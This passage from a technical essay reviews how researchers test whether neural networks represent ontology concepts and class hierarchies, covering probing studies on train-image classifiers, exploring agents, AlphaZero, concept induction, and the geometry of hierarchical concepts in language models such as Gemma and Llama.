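The entry under inheritance for the third agent is uncertain because using a food signal does not guarantee inheritance. When the agent learns not to eat pears on a full stomach, the training program might adjust the weights that lead from the food signal to eating, in which case the agent will also stop eating apples when full. It might instead adjust weights that only the pear signal affects, and the agent will go on overeating apples even though its food signal still controls whether it eats them. An agent without any food signal might also extend the lesson from pears to apples merely because the two look alike, so a tester needs a comparison with something that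 resembles an apple but is not food.

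## Finding an ontology's concepts in a network's activations

Testing for presence requires a mapping, a rule that assigns an ontology's concepts to patterns of activations. The mapping is usually a set of probes, one for each concept. One of the more thorough tests of this kind used image classifiers and an ontology of trains instead of agents and an ontology of food.

### Mapping networks

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), trained three classifiers on drawings of trains, one to recognise each of the types A, B and C. The drawings differ in the number, length and shape of the wagons and in the circles and other figures inside them. Each classifier learned from 25,000 images, labelled only as belonging to its type or not, and classified about 99 per cent of 10,000 new images correctly.

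The researchers also wrote an ontology that describes the trains in terms a person might use. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon with other figures inside is a freight wagon. Further axioms build on these to define the three types. The sign ≡ means that each side subsumes the other.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | Type A consists of war trains and empty trains |
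| TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | Type B consists of passenger trains and long freight trains |
| LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain | A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train |
| TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain | Type C consists of rural trains and mixed trains |
| ∃has.FreightWagon ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon ⊑ MixedTrain | A train with a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon is a mixed train |

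None of this was used to train the classifiers. The type C classifier, for example, was trained without labels for rural or mixed trains.

For each concept and each classifier, the researchers then trained a small probe, which they call a mapping network. It takes the activations of the classifier's last few layers, roughly 10,500 numbers, and estimates whether the concept applies to the train in the image. They tried both a single artificial neuron and a network with layers of ten, five and one neurons. They trained each mapping network on 800 labelled images, used another 200 to select the best version, and tested it on 1,000 more. Half of the images showed the concept, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

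They did not expect to find every concept. Their hypothesis was that a network represents the concepts that matter for its task, and they used the ontology to define which ones matter. A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂, given a TBox T, if there is some ABox A of simple facts for which three conditions hold for a new individual x:

1. C₂(x) does not follow from T and A.
2. C₂(x) does follow from T, A and C₁(x).
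3. T, A and C₁(x) do not contradict one another.

In other words, there is a situation in which learning C₁ lets us conclude that C₂ holds. Suppose we know only that a train has a passenger car and an empty wagon. We cannot conclude that it is a mixed train, but we can once we learn that it also has a freight wagon. "Has a freight wagon" is therefore relevant to "mixed train", and so to type C.

In the grid world, "apple" is relevant to "food", because Apple(x) is enough to conclude Food(x). "Food" is not relevant to "apple" under the six axioms, since they allow other foods. "Stone" is not relevant to "food" either, because Stone(x) can only show that x is not food. This last result is odd, since an agent that wastes energy on stones has good reason to recognise them. The researchers seem to use the term more broadly than their definition allows. They count "has a long wagon" as relevant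 to type C, although the printed axioms for that type mention long wagons only as something a rural train must not have.

The tests covered eleven concepts on all three classifiers. Accuracy was usually highest for relevant concepts and lowest for irrelevant ones. Each classifier's four best relevant concepts had accuracies between 93.7 and 99.5 per cent. The concept "has a reinforced car" was easier to read from the type A classifier, which can use it to recognise war trains, than from the other two.

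The concept "has an open-roof car" is relevant to none of the three types, and no mapping network could read it from any classifier. The drawings show the roofs, so the classifiers either dropped this detail before their last layers or kept it in a form that a small probe cannot use.

The concept "has a long wagon" is relevant to type B, but its mapping network did poorly on the type B classifier. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain that the classifier doesn't need this concept because it has learned "long train" and "passenger train". The foraging agent that merged apples and pears also dropped a distinction it didn't need.

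The opposite happened with "long train" in the type C classifier. The concept is irrelevant to type C, but the mapping network could read it. The researchers attributed this to a bias in the data, since most type C trains in the images happened to be long. The ontology shows which concepts a network could use if it followed the definitions, but a network learns whatever works on its training images, including accidental correlations.

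The next step was to find the smallest set of activations a probe needs to detect a concept. The procedure works backwards through the layers, repeatedly discards the least useful fifth of the inputs, and keeps the smallest set that gives the highest accuracy. On average, 5 per cent of the activations were enough. For "empty train" in the type A classifier, two activations out of 10,480 gave an accuracy of 99.4 per cent, and for "war train" four gave 99.3 per cent. The classifier seems to distinguish these two kinds of train, which make up type A, even though it only has to output the general class. A probe that merely detected type A would wrongly answer yes to every war train when asked about empty trains, so it could not reach 99.4 per cent unless war trains were almost absent from the test images.

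A mapping network might still reach high accuracy by responding to something other than the concept. To check, the researchers slid a grey square across 100 images and recorded how the outputs of twelve mapping networks changed with its position. For a train with a single passenger car, the output for "has a passenger car" fell when the square covered that car. For a train with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both, which is correct because one long wagon is enough. The researchers judged by eye that the pattern made sense in 94 per cent of the images, so the figure depends on their standard, but the individual cases are hard to explain if the mapping networks relied on meaningless correlations.

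The researchers did this to justify the classifiers' outputs in logical terms. Suppose the type B classifier outputs yes for an image i₁, and the mapping networks classify i₁ as a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The researchers add these three facts to the ABox, and a reasoning program searches for a minimal set of facts and axioms from which TypeB(i₁) follows. The set contains two facts, that i₁ is a long train and that it is a freight train, and two axioms, that any train that is both is a long freight train and that long freight trains are of type B.

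De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested the justifications on 1,000 images for each classifier. All the justifications for an image were correct for 85.5 per cent of images for type A, 94.2 per cent for type B and 90.6 per cent for type C. "Correct" here means that the mapping networks read the concepts in the justification correctly, not that the classifier reached its output by the same route. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare their justifications to the reasons people give when asked to explain a choice afterwards. The inference from "long" and "freight" to "long freight train" comes from the ontology, and nobody checked whether the classifier makes the same inference.

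### Agents that explore and play

Classifiers learn from labels that people choose, and in the train study the type labels came from the same ontology as the concepts. An agent instead gets only observations and rewards. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) tested what agents retain about the objects around them.

Their agents move about an L-shaped room that contains objects of 50 types, such as chairs, buses and rubber ducks, in ten colours. An agent sees a small image of what is in front of it and earns a point each time it reaches an object it has not yet visited. After 30 seconds, the researchers give a second network, the decoder, a copy of the agent's internal state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?", which the decoder must answer in one word. If the red object is out of sight by then,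 the answer has to come from the agent's memory. Training on the questions changes only the decoder, so the agent cannot learn from them.

One agent learned only to explore. Two others also learned to predict what they would see several steps later. CPC|A learned to tell the actual future view from views picked at random, and SimCore learned to generate the future view as an image. For comparison, the researchers trained a decoder whose agent saw only blank images, to measure how often guessing common answers succeeds. They also trained an agent that, unlike the others, received the corrections from the questions.

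| Accuracy (per cent) | Blank images | Plain agent | CPC\|A | SimCore | Agent trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object with a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour of the object with a given shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Whether there is an object of a given type | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Number of objects of a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
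| Colour of one object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

All the agents that could see explored well and visited every object in the room more than once. Yet the decoder identified shapes from the plain agent's state no better than chance, even though someone watching that agent move between objects might well think it knew what they were. SimCore's state contained the objects' shapes and colours and some information about their positions. The decoder could even answer questions about combinations of colour and shape absent from its own training, such as a blue table when it had seen only other blue things and other tables, though less accurately.

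The result for CPC|A is harder to interpret. With a different decoder, Das and colleagues reconstructed a map of the room better from CPC|A's state than from the plain agent's. So CPC|A retained more about its surroundings, but not in a form from which the original decoder could extract the names of objects. Since a decoder can miss information that is present, a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

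None of the question templates is about kinds. The decoder had to answer whether there was a bus, but never whether there was a vehicle. The list of objects includes both "chair" and "arm chair", and the scoring treats them as unrelated answers, so "chair" would be marked wrong for an arm chair. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an exploring agent can represent specific classes, but no evidence about general ones.

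The strongest evidence that agents can arrive at human concepts without human examples comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched the program's network for concepts that chess players use, ranging from the existence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to mobility and an overall evaluation of the position. Ordinary chess programs contain formulas for many of these concepts, so the researchers could label any number of positions automatically. Their probes were linear, meaning they could only take a weighted sum of activations, and sparse, meaning most of the weights had to be zero.

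The probes recovered many of the concepts, though usually not completely. Because the process was automatic, McGrath and colleagues could repeat it for every block of layers and at many points in training. Many concepts emerged at about the same time early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from the human concepts. At first the number and value of the pieces mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

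McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show correlation, not causation. The concepts they probe for also describe whole positions and are often matters of degree, so they do not form a hierarchy of kinds. Other researchers have used similar probes to find plans in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Such networks may also represent concepts that humans do not have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts in AlphaZero that did not start from human labels, and tests of whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

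### Concept induction

To use a probe, a researcher must first guess which concept to look for in the activations. Concept induction avoids this guess by starting from a single neuron and searching an existing hierarchy for a class that describes the inputs to which the neuron responds.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. The researchers studied a late layer of 64 neurons. Their hierarchy of about two million classes came from Wikipedia's categories. People had already listed the objects in each photograph, and the researchers linked each object to the class with the same name.

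For every neuron they formed a set P of photographs that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and a set N of those that activated it to at most 20 per cent. A program then searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that applied to the photographs in P and not to those in N. It ranked each candidate E by its coverage,

coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|,

where Z₁ contains the photographs in P to which E applies, and Z₂ those in N to which it does not. A coverage of 1 means that E separates the two sets perfectly.

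Every neuron that responded to anything received a label with a coverage above 0.96, but a label can score this high without describing what the neuron responds to. If P has 20 photographs and N has 980, a class that applies to none of the 1,000 has a coverage of 0.98. With two million classes to choose from, some will also fit by chance. Dalal and colleagues therefore treated the labels as hypotheses and tested them on new pictures from Google Images.

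The top label for one neuron was "crosswalk". Of 186 pictures found by searching for that word, 88.7 per cent activated the neuron, compared with 28.9 per cent of the pictures found with other neurons' labels. A label passed if at least 80 per cent of its own pictures activated its neuron. Labels passed for 20 of the 50 neurons that responded to anything. "Fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.99 but failed, because fewer than 6 per cent of pictures of fire hydrants activated its neuron.

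The paper counts a picture as activating a neuron only if it reaches 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, but the reported averages are inconsistent with this. For the crosswalk neuron, the threshold would be 8.72. In a further test, 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures supposedly reached it, so their mean activation should be at least about 8, but the reported mean is 4.17. The figures would be consistent if "activate" meant any response above zero. The neuron still responds much more strongly to crosswalks than to other pictures, which have a mean of 0.67, but it is a less decisive detector than the paper's description suggests.

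In that further test, the researchers checked whether each of the 20 neurons responded more strongly to pictures matching its label than to other pictures. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them. The exception was the "building" neuron, which responded to 81 per cent of the pictures of buildings and 73 per cent of the others. "Building" is one of the most general labels, which may be why it did worst, but one case cannot establish this.

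*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared these labels with labels from two other methods. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to choose from 20,000 common English words, produced labels that passed both tests for 8 neurons. The language model GPT-4, working from lists of the objects in the photographs, produced passing labels for 25 neurons, more than concept induction did, but there were only 12 different labels among them.

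For the crosswalk neuron, GPT-4 proposed "street scene". In the final test, 90.5 per cent of street scenes activated the neuron, as did 30.4 per cent of other pictures. The figures for "crosswalk" were 91.5 and 28.9 per cent. Both labels pass comfortably, with nearly the same results, but a crosswalk is a part of a street scene, not a kind of street scene. If a method cannot distinguish a part from its whole, it will also be difficult to use it to determine the level of a class hierarchy at which a neuron's concept lies.

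Concept induction depends on the vocabulary it searches. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) replaced the Wikipedia classes with ranges of measured visual properties, such as edge strength or texture coarseness. It gave the networks only small patches, mostly showing background, from photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. An earlier study had found that such networks could often classify a picture from one of these patches alone.

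They tested 48,013 neuron-description pairs on held-out images. A description counted as valid if it went with significantly stronger activation and the difference was at least moderately large. Overall, 27.4 per cent of the pairs met both conditions, with an average of 40.2 per cent in the middle layers and 12.0 per cent in the deepest. One would expect earlier layers to respond to edges and textures, and the two most successful families of descriptions were tried only in the middle layers, so the fall doesn't mean that deep layers have fewer concepts. As with AlphaZero, the researchers caution that these associations do not show what influences the networks' decisions.

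### Whether the probe does the work

The main objection to probing is that a powerful enough probe may itself compute the concept rather than detect it in the network's activations. A photograph of an apple contains enough information to recognise the apple, so such a probe could succeed on any network that passed the picture on more or less intact, even if the network had no concept of apples.

Information theory makes the point exact. If the activations X are calculated from an input S and nothing else, then for any concept Y,

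I(X; Y) ≤ I(S; Y).

A layer's activations can't contain more information about apples than the input image does. But the network can change the form of that information, so that a simple probe can extract from the activations what only a complicated probe could extract from the pixels. We need a baseline to interpret a probe's accuracy.

In two studies, comparing the activations with the input showed that the network had already done part of the processing needed to recognise the concepts. McGrath and colleagues found that the same kind of probe predicted many chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the board position as the network receives it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained new image classifiers, choosing from 22 designs, to recognise their concepts directly from the drawings. The mapping networks generally did better than these classifiers, especially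 with few labelled examples, despite being much smaller.

Even if a network makes a concept easier to read, training may not be the reason. A network with random weights also transforms its input, and by chance some of its activations may be easier for a probe to use than raw pixels. Researchers often check for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If a probe finds apples with 90 per cent accuracy in the trained agent and 85 per cent in the untrained one, training has contributed little. McGrath and colleagues tracked concepts from the untrained network onwards, so they could see the accuracy rise as AlphaZero learned. The train study has no untrained network, but it compares three trained ones. The same concept was easier to read from a classifier that needed it than from one that did not, which is hard to explain if the probes computed the concept themselves.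 The classifiers also differed in design, however, which may account for some of the difference.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced for language models in 2019, test the probe itself. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 per cent on both, its selectivity is zero, and the scores show only that it can memorise well.

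For class hierarchies, the natural control is an arbitrary class. In the agent with separate habits, a linear probe can detect food by adding the apple and pear signals. If stones and logs have signals too, a linear probe can detect "apple or stone" just as easily, so the agent represents food no more than it represents "apple or stone". The same is true of any of the sixteen possible groups of the four object types, including the empty group and the group of all four.

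Adding more types of object doesn't help. Das and colleagues used 50 types, including eight vehicles, from a carriage to a rocket, and there are more than 500 million ways to choose eight types out of 50. If each type has its own pattern of activations, and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others, then a linear probe can separate any of those groups from the other types. A decoder that answered "Is there a vehicle?" correctly would therefore not show that the agent groups vehicles together.

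A better test is to leave some members of the category out of the probe's training. The researcher trains the probe on cars, buses, trains and boats, with chairs and bottles as negative examples, and then tests it on helicopters. A probe trained on an arbitrary group would have no basis for recognizing a new member. If the vehicle probe responds to helicopters, the network's activations for vehicles must have something in common that did not come from training the probe. The shared feature might only be appearance, so the negative examples should include things that look like vehicles but are not.

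One can also restrict the probe so that it can compute very little, which was one reason to prefer sparse linear probes for AlphaZero. But a very simple probe may miss a concept that is present in a more complex form, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that linear probes are in general not enough for the concepts of an ontology. Their own larger probe, however, might learn to compute the concept itself. With 10,480 inputs and a first layer of ten neurons, it has more than 100,000 adjustable weights and only 800 examples to learn from. Their best answer to this objection is the search for smaller sets of inputs, since a probe that detects "empty train" from two activations can't be doing much of the recognition itself.

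A researcher can report results for a range of probe sizes. Das and colleagues varied the number of steps their decoder could take. Its accuracy on SimCore rose up to twelve steps and then declined, while its accuracy on the plain agent stayed at chance throughout. The choice of decoder therefore affects SimCore's exact score but not the finding that the two agents differ.

### Two concepts without a relation

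Probes that pass all these checks would show that the concepts are present, but not how they are related. In the scene network, Dalal and colleagues also trained probes on all 64 neurons together. The linear probe for "skyscraper" classified about 97 per cent of new pictures correctly, and the one for "building" about 87 per cent. A more flexible probe for "building" reached 94 per cent. Both concepts can therefore be read from the same activations. Every skyscraper is a building, but the researchers tested each probe on its own set of pictures and did not report whether the "building" probe also gives a positive result when the "skyscraper" probe does.

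We can't tell from the probes' accuracies whether the agent's state registers food whenever it registers an apple. In the earlier example of ten thousand turns of the foraging game, a thousand had an apple ahead. If the apple probe makes no mistakes and the food probe is right on 95 per cent of turns, the food probe makes 500 mistakes, all of which could fall on turns with an apple ahead. The agent's state would then register an apple without registering food on half of those thousand turns.

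## Whether one concept's representation contains another's

Inclusion here means that the agent registers food whenever it registers an apple, but not the reverse. To test for it, a researcher can train a probe for each concept and count the turns on which each probe fires. Researchers who study language models have mostly looked for the same relation in the geometry of the vectors that a network uses for words and classes. In both approaches, the researcher's labels already count every apple as food, which can make a network appear to have inclusion when it doesn't.

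### Counting where two probes fire

Suppose a researcher runs both probes on 10,000 turns of the foraging game. The apple probe fires on 1,000 turns, and the food probe also fires on 970 of those. Three very different food probes could give this result.

| | Ordinary food probe | Probe that almost always fires | Probe that only detects apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on which it fires | 2,000 | 9,700 | 1,000 |
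| Overall firing rate | 20% | 97% | 10% |
| Rate when the apple probe fires | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Share of its firings on which the apple probe also fires | 48.5% | 10% | 97% |

The overall rate identifies a probe that fires on almost every turn. If a probe fires on 97 per cent of all turns, it would fire on 97 per cent of the apple turns even if it had no connection with apples. The reverse direction identifies a probe that detects only apples, which might result from training on levels with hardly any pears. In that case the two probes detect the same thing, and neither concept contains the other. The researcher therefore has to report the overall rate and the reverse direction along with the 97 per cent figure.

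The counts also depend on where the researcher sets the thresholds. A probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it "fires" when that number is above the threshold she chose, say 0.5. If she lowers the threshold for food to 0.2, the probe fires on more of the apple turns, but also on more of the other turns. She can avoid thresholds by checking on every turn whether the food score is at least as high as the apple score. This comparison only makes sense if both probes are calibrated, so that, for example, the thing is present on about 70 per cent of the turns that score 0.7.

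Even the ordinary food probe does not establish much by itself, because the researcher labelled every turn with an apple as a turn with food, so any probe that learned its labels well has to fire on apples. The apple probe's mistakes are more informative. Suppose it fired at a round red stone on 40 of the 1,000 turns. If the food probe fires on 34 of those 40, and on only 5 per cent of the turns with other stones, then the mistake about apples has probably carried over to food, though the researcher would want to check other kinds of mistake too.

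A researcher could train the food probe without apples, as she might train a vehicle probe without helicopters, but she would need a game with more foods than this one. If pears are the only other food, she will have trained a pear probe, and its failure to respond to an apple will mean very little.

### A right angle between parent and child

Counting requires a series of situations in which each concept is sometimes present and sometimes absent. In a language model, researchers can also study the concepts directly, because the last layer holds a fixed vector for every word. Park, Choe and colleagues worked out what the vectors for a class and its subclass should look like, and checked the prediction against WordNet, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024).

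A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). Each token y in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) has an output vector γ(y). The model gives the next token the probability

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The dot product λ(x) · γ(y) multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so a token becomes likely when its vector points the same way as the text vector.

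Park and colleagues define hierarchy by sets of tokens. A concept z is subordinate to a concept w if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w), where Y(mammal), for example, contains tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". This is the condition I(C) ⊆ I(D) for a single interpretation, the vocabulary, so two classes that share all their words would count as subordinate to each other.

Park and colleagues then ask what a vector must do to represent "animal" and nothing else. Adding it to the text vector should make animal words more likely without changing the language of the text, or anything else that can vary independently of whether the text is about an animal. It also should not change the odds between one animal and another, because then it would partly represent the difference between, say, mammals and birds. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a larger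 one than "cat", adding the vector would favour dogs over cats. All other words must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. They write the animal vector as ℓ_animal and choose its length so that its dot product with every animal word equals its squared length.

The prediction about hierarchies comes from the same requirement. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is the direction that leads from the other animals to the mammals. Pushing the text towards "animal" must not move it along that direction, so the two have to be at right angles:

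ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The child's vector is thus the parent's vector plus a vector perpendicular to the parent's. In two dimensions, food could be (1, 0) and apple (1, 1). The difference, apple − food, is (0, 1), and its dot product with food is 0. The relation doesn't hold in reverse, since apple · (food − apple) is −1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the child's vector is longer than the parent's. In this example, apple has length √2 and food has length 1.

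Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the scale of each axis, and the model's predictions do not determine the scale. One can stretch the space of output vectors and shrink the space of text vectors to match, and every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues choose the scale by a transformation called whitening,

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

which subtracts the average output vector and rescales the rest until the vocabulary is spread equally in all directions. They justify it by earlier work in which concepts that can vary freely, such as male or female and French or English, came out perpendicular under this choice. Much depends on it. When they only centred the vectors and skipped the rescaling, the right angles between parents and children disappeared.

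### The WordNet tests

The main tests used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each as a vector of 2,048 numbers. Park and colleagues took every WordNet synset with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb classes. For each class, they looked for a direction along which its words lie close together and far from other words.

The researchers first estimated each vector from 70 per cent of the class's words and tested it on the rest. In theory, the held-out words should score 1 and random words 0, and for most classes the averages were close to those values. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words scored about 0. A vector estimated from some animal words therefore also picks out other animal words, which would not happen with an arbitrary collection of words.

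Next they pushed from one class towards another and measured the change in the log-odds between pairs of words. On average, pushing from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 and changed the log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word by −0.06. For "fluid" to "solid", the change was 9.83 for the higher pair and 0.38 for the lower pair, "crystal" and "food". However, the change for mammal and reptile words has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. The calculation uses no text, because at the last layer the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, which is the same for any input.

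The last test checked for the right angle directly. For each class, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. A cosine of 0 means a right angle, and 1 or −1 means the vectors lie on one line. The cosines were close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. The pattern was the same for verbs, and for nouns in a second model, LLaMA-3-8B.

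### Whether the right angles are trivial

In 2024 *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that these results would appear almost anywhere, mainly because unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine between two random vectors of n numbers averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 numbers. Whitening brings the word vectors even closer to perpendicular. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make every word's vector exactly perpendicular to every other.

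The post illustrates this with a vocabulary of six letters and some invented concepts. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", d, e and f are "rubes", and a alone is a "lant". If the six letter vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the predicted right angle appears between "blegg" and "lant", although neither means anything. (The post defines the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. With the average, (a + b + c)/3, the result is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the point survives the correction.)

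The post also reports using the original code to plot words for emotions, five categories of random objects, and then the animal categories with random output vectors in place of Gemma's. The plots looked much like the published ones. "Joy" words even appeared perpendicular to "sadness", though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the joy plot did not include an estimate of a joy vector. When he computed one from the post's word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the sadness and joy vectors was 0.68, so the two were far from perpendicular. He agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and said that a second version of the paper added them.

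One baseline gave each class a random class as its parent. The cosines between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference then moved far from 0, so high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles found with true parents. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, but if a child and its supposed parent are unrelated and equal in length, the difference between them has a cosine of about −0.71 with the parent.

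The bleggs are a harder case, because the class of bleggs does contain the lants. Park and colleagues tested nested classes like these by shuffling the output vectors among the words while keeping WordNet's classes. "Mammal" then stood for a random set of vectors inside a larger random set called "animal", and the right angles were still there. The post was therefore correct that putting one list of words inside another is enough to produce the right angles, whatever the network has learned.

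To remove the effect, the researchers estimated each vector from a separate random 70 per cent of its class's words, so that the parent's list no longer contained every word in the child's. The real vectors stayed at right angles, but the shuffled ones did not, with cosines around −0.2. That is close to the value of roughly −0.24 expected for unrelated words when the parent class is twice as large as the child.

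I think the real vectors hold up because animal words resemble one another in the model, so any large sample of them gives nearly the same vector as the full list. That is good evidence that "animal" and "mammal" are each real groupings for Gemma. It is weaker evidence about the relation between them, since the researchers took both the lists and the choice of parent from WordNet. The similarity between siblings is a better sign of structure that the lists did not supply. "Bird" and "mammal" have no words in common, but their vectors are alike, as they should be if both contain the vector for "animal". After shuffling, siblings were nearly perpendicular.

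The method doesn't transfer directly to an agent that acts. The foraging agent has an output vector for each action instead of each word, and there is no action called "apple". Researchers have to look for its concepts in earlier layers, whose geometry Park and colleagues describe as an open question.

### A map for each level

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied the middle layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They also wanted to include names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They looked for a rule that maps an item's activations to its parent.

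The rule is a map of the form R(s) = Ws + b, where s is the activation vector at the last token of the item's name in a middle layer, and R(s) should approximate the vector for the parent's name in a later layer. The matrix W describes how the later activations respond to small changes in the earlier ones, averaged over eight examples. Each level of each hierarchy has its own map, so the step from "dolphin" to "cetacean" uses a different one from the step from "cetacean" to "mammal". Inverting a map turns each parent into a direction in the space of its children's activations. To classify a new item, the researchers choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the item's activations.

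They tested places, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms, and split each hierarchy near the top into training and test branches. For instance, they trained the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only the relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice question, since there is little point in searching a model for a fact it cannot produce.

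They also tried an intervention on every item. In a prompt about Paris, for example, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activations at the last token of "Paris", in every layer, and added the direction for "part of Germany". The intervention succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows, for each model and domain, the share of items classified correctly and the share of interventions that succeeded.

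| Accuracy / successful interventions | Places | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

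The two scores can be far apart. In Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent for 80 per cent of organisms, but changing the activations along the same directions changed the model's answer only 12 per cent of the time. A high first score therefore doesn't establish that the researchers have found the model's concept of a mammal. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the features behind this model's predictions may not be linear. The edit also changed only the last token of the item's name, so the model may have used information from elsewhere in the prompt. Either way, the directions that reveal the parent mostly don't determine the answer. A much cruder method, averaging the activations of each parent's children, did about as well at changing this model's answers about organisms, succeeding 15 per cent of the time on a slightly different set of items.

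The same gap appeared when the researchers trained a map on one domain and used it on another. Accuracy often remained fairly high, but the interventions failed much more often, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. The domains still have something in common. The researchers compared the shapes of the clouds of parent directions, using a measure that ignores which point is which. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and an ordinary collection of nouns.

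High accuracy at each step does not guarantee a consistent chain. For "dolphin", the maps for Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct first parent, Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then placed it under fish. For the Chinese town of Leping, they gave India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region, which cannot both be right. The levels can disagree because each has a separate map. If each of two steps is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 64 per cent of the time. In an ontology, Dolphin ⊑ Mammal follows from Dolphin ⊑ Cetacea and Cetacea ⊑ Mammal with no further chance of error. The mistake about dolphins probably comes from the linear map rather than the model, since an item was included only if the model answered the questions correctly. But to claim that a network's concepts form a hierarchy, a tester has to score whole chains as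 well as single links.

The type of link also matters. The places are linked by part-of relations, since Tokyo is a part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. Lionel Messi is an instance of a soccer player, and only the next link, from soccer player to athlete, joins two classes. Similarly, Toyota is an instance of an automotive company. The organisms come closest to a class hierarchy throughout, and interventions on them succeeded between 12 and 65 per cent of the time. Interventions on places succeeded more consistently, between 55 and 65 per cent of the time, but a network could do well there by representing a map of the world. Averaging the five domains would mix relations that an ontology keeps separate.

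### Geometry from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation of the right angles and clusters that doesn't require language models to have a special mechanism for kinds. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text, and that alone is enough to produce the geometry.

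They measure how strongly two words i and j go together by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the words and P_ij is the probability of finding them near each other. M is 0 if they meet no more often than chance, and 1 if they meet three times as often. In a large body of text, the average value of M fell roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between two words.

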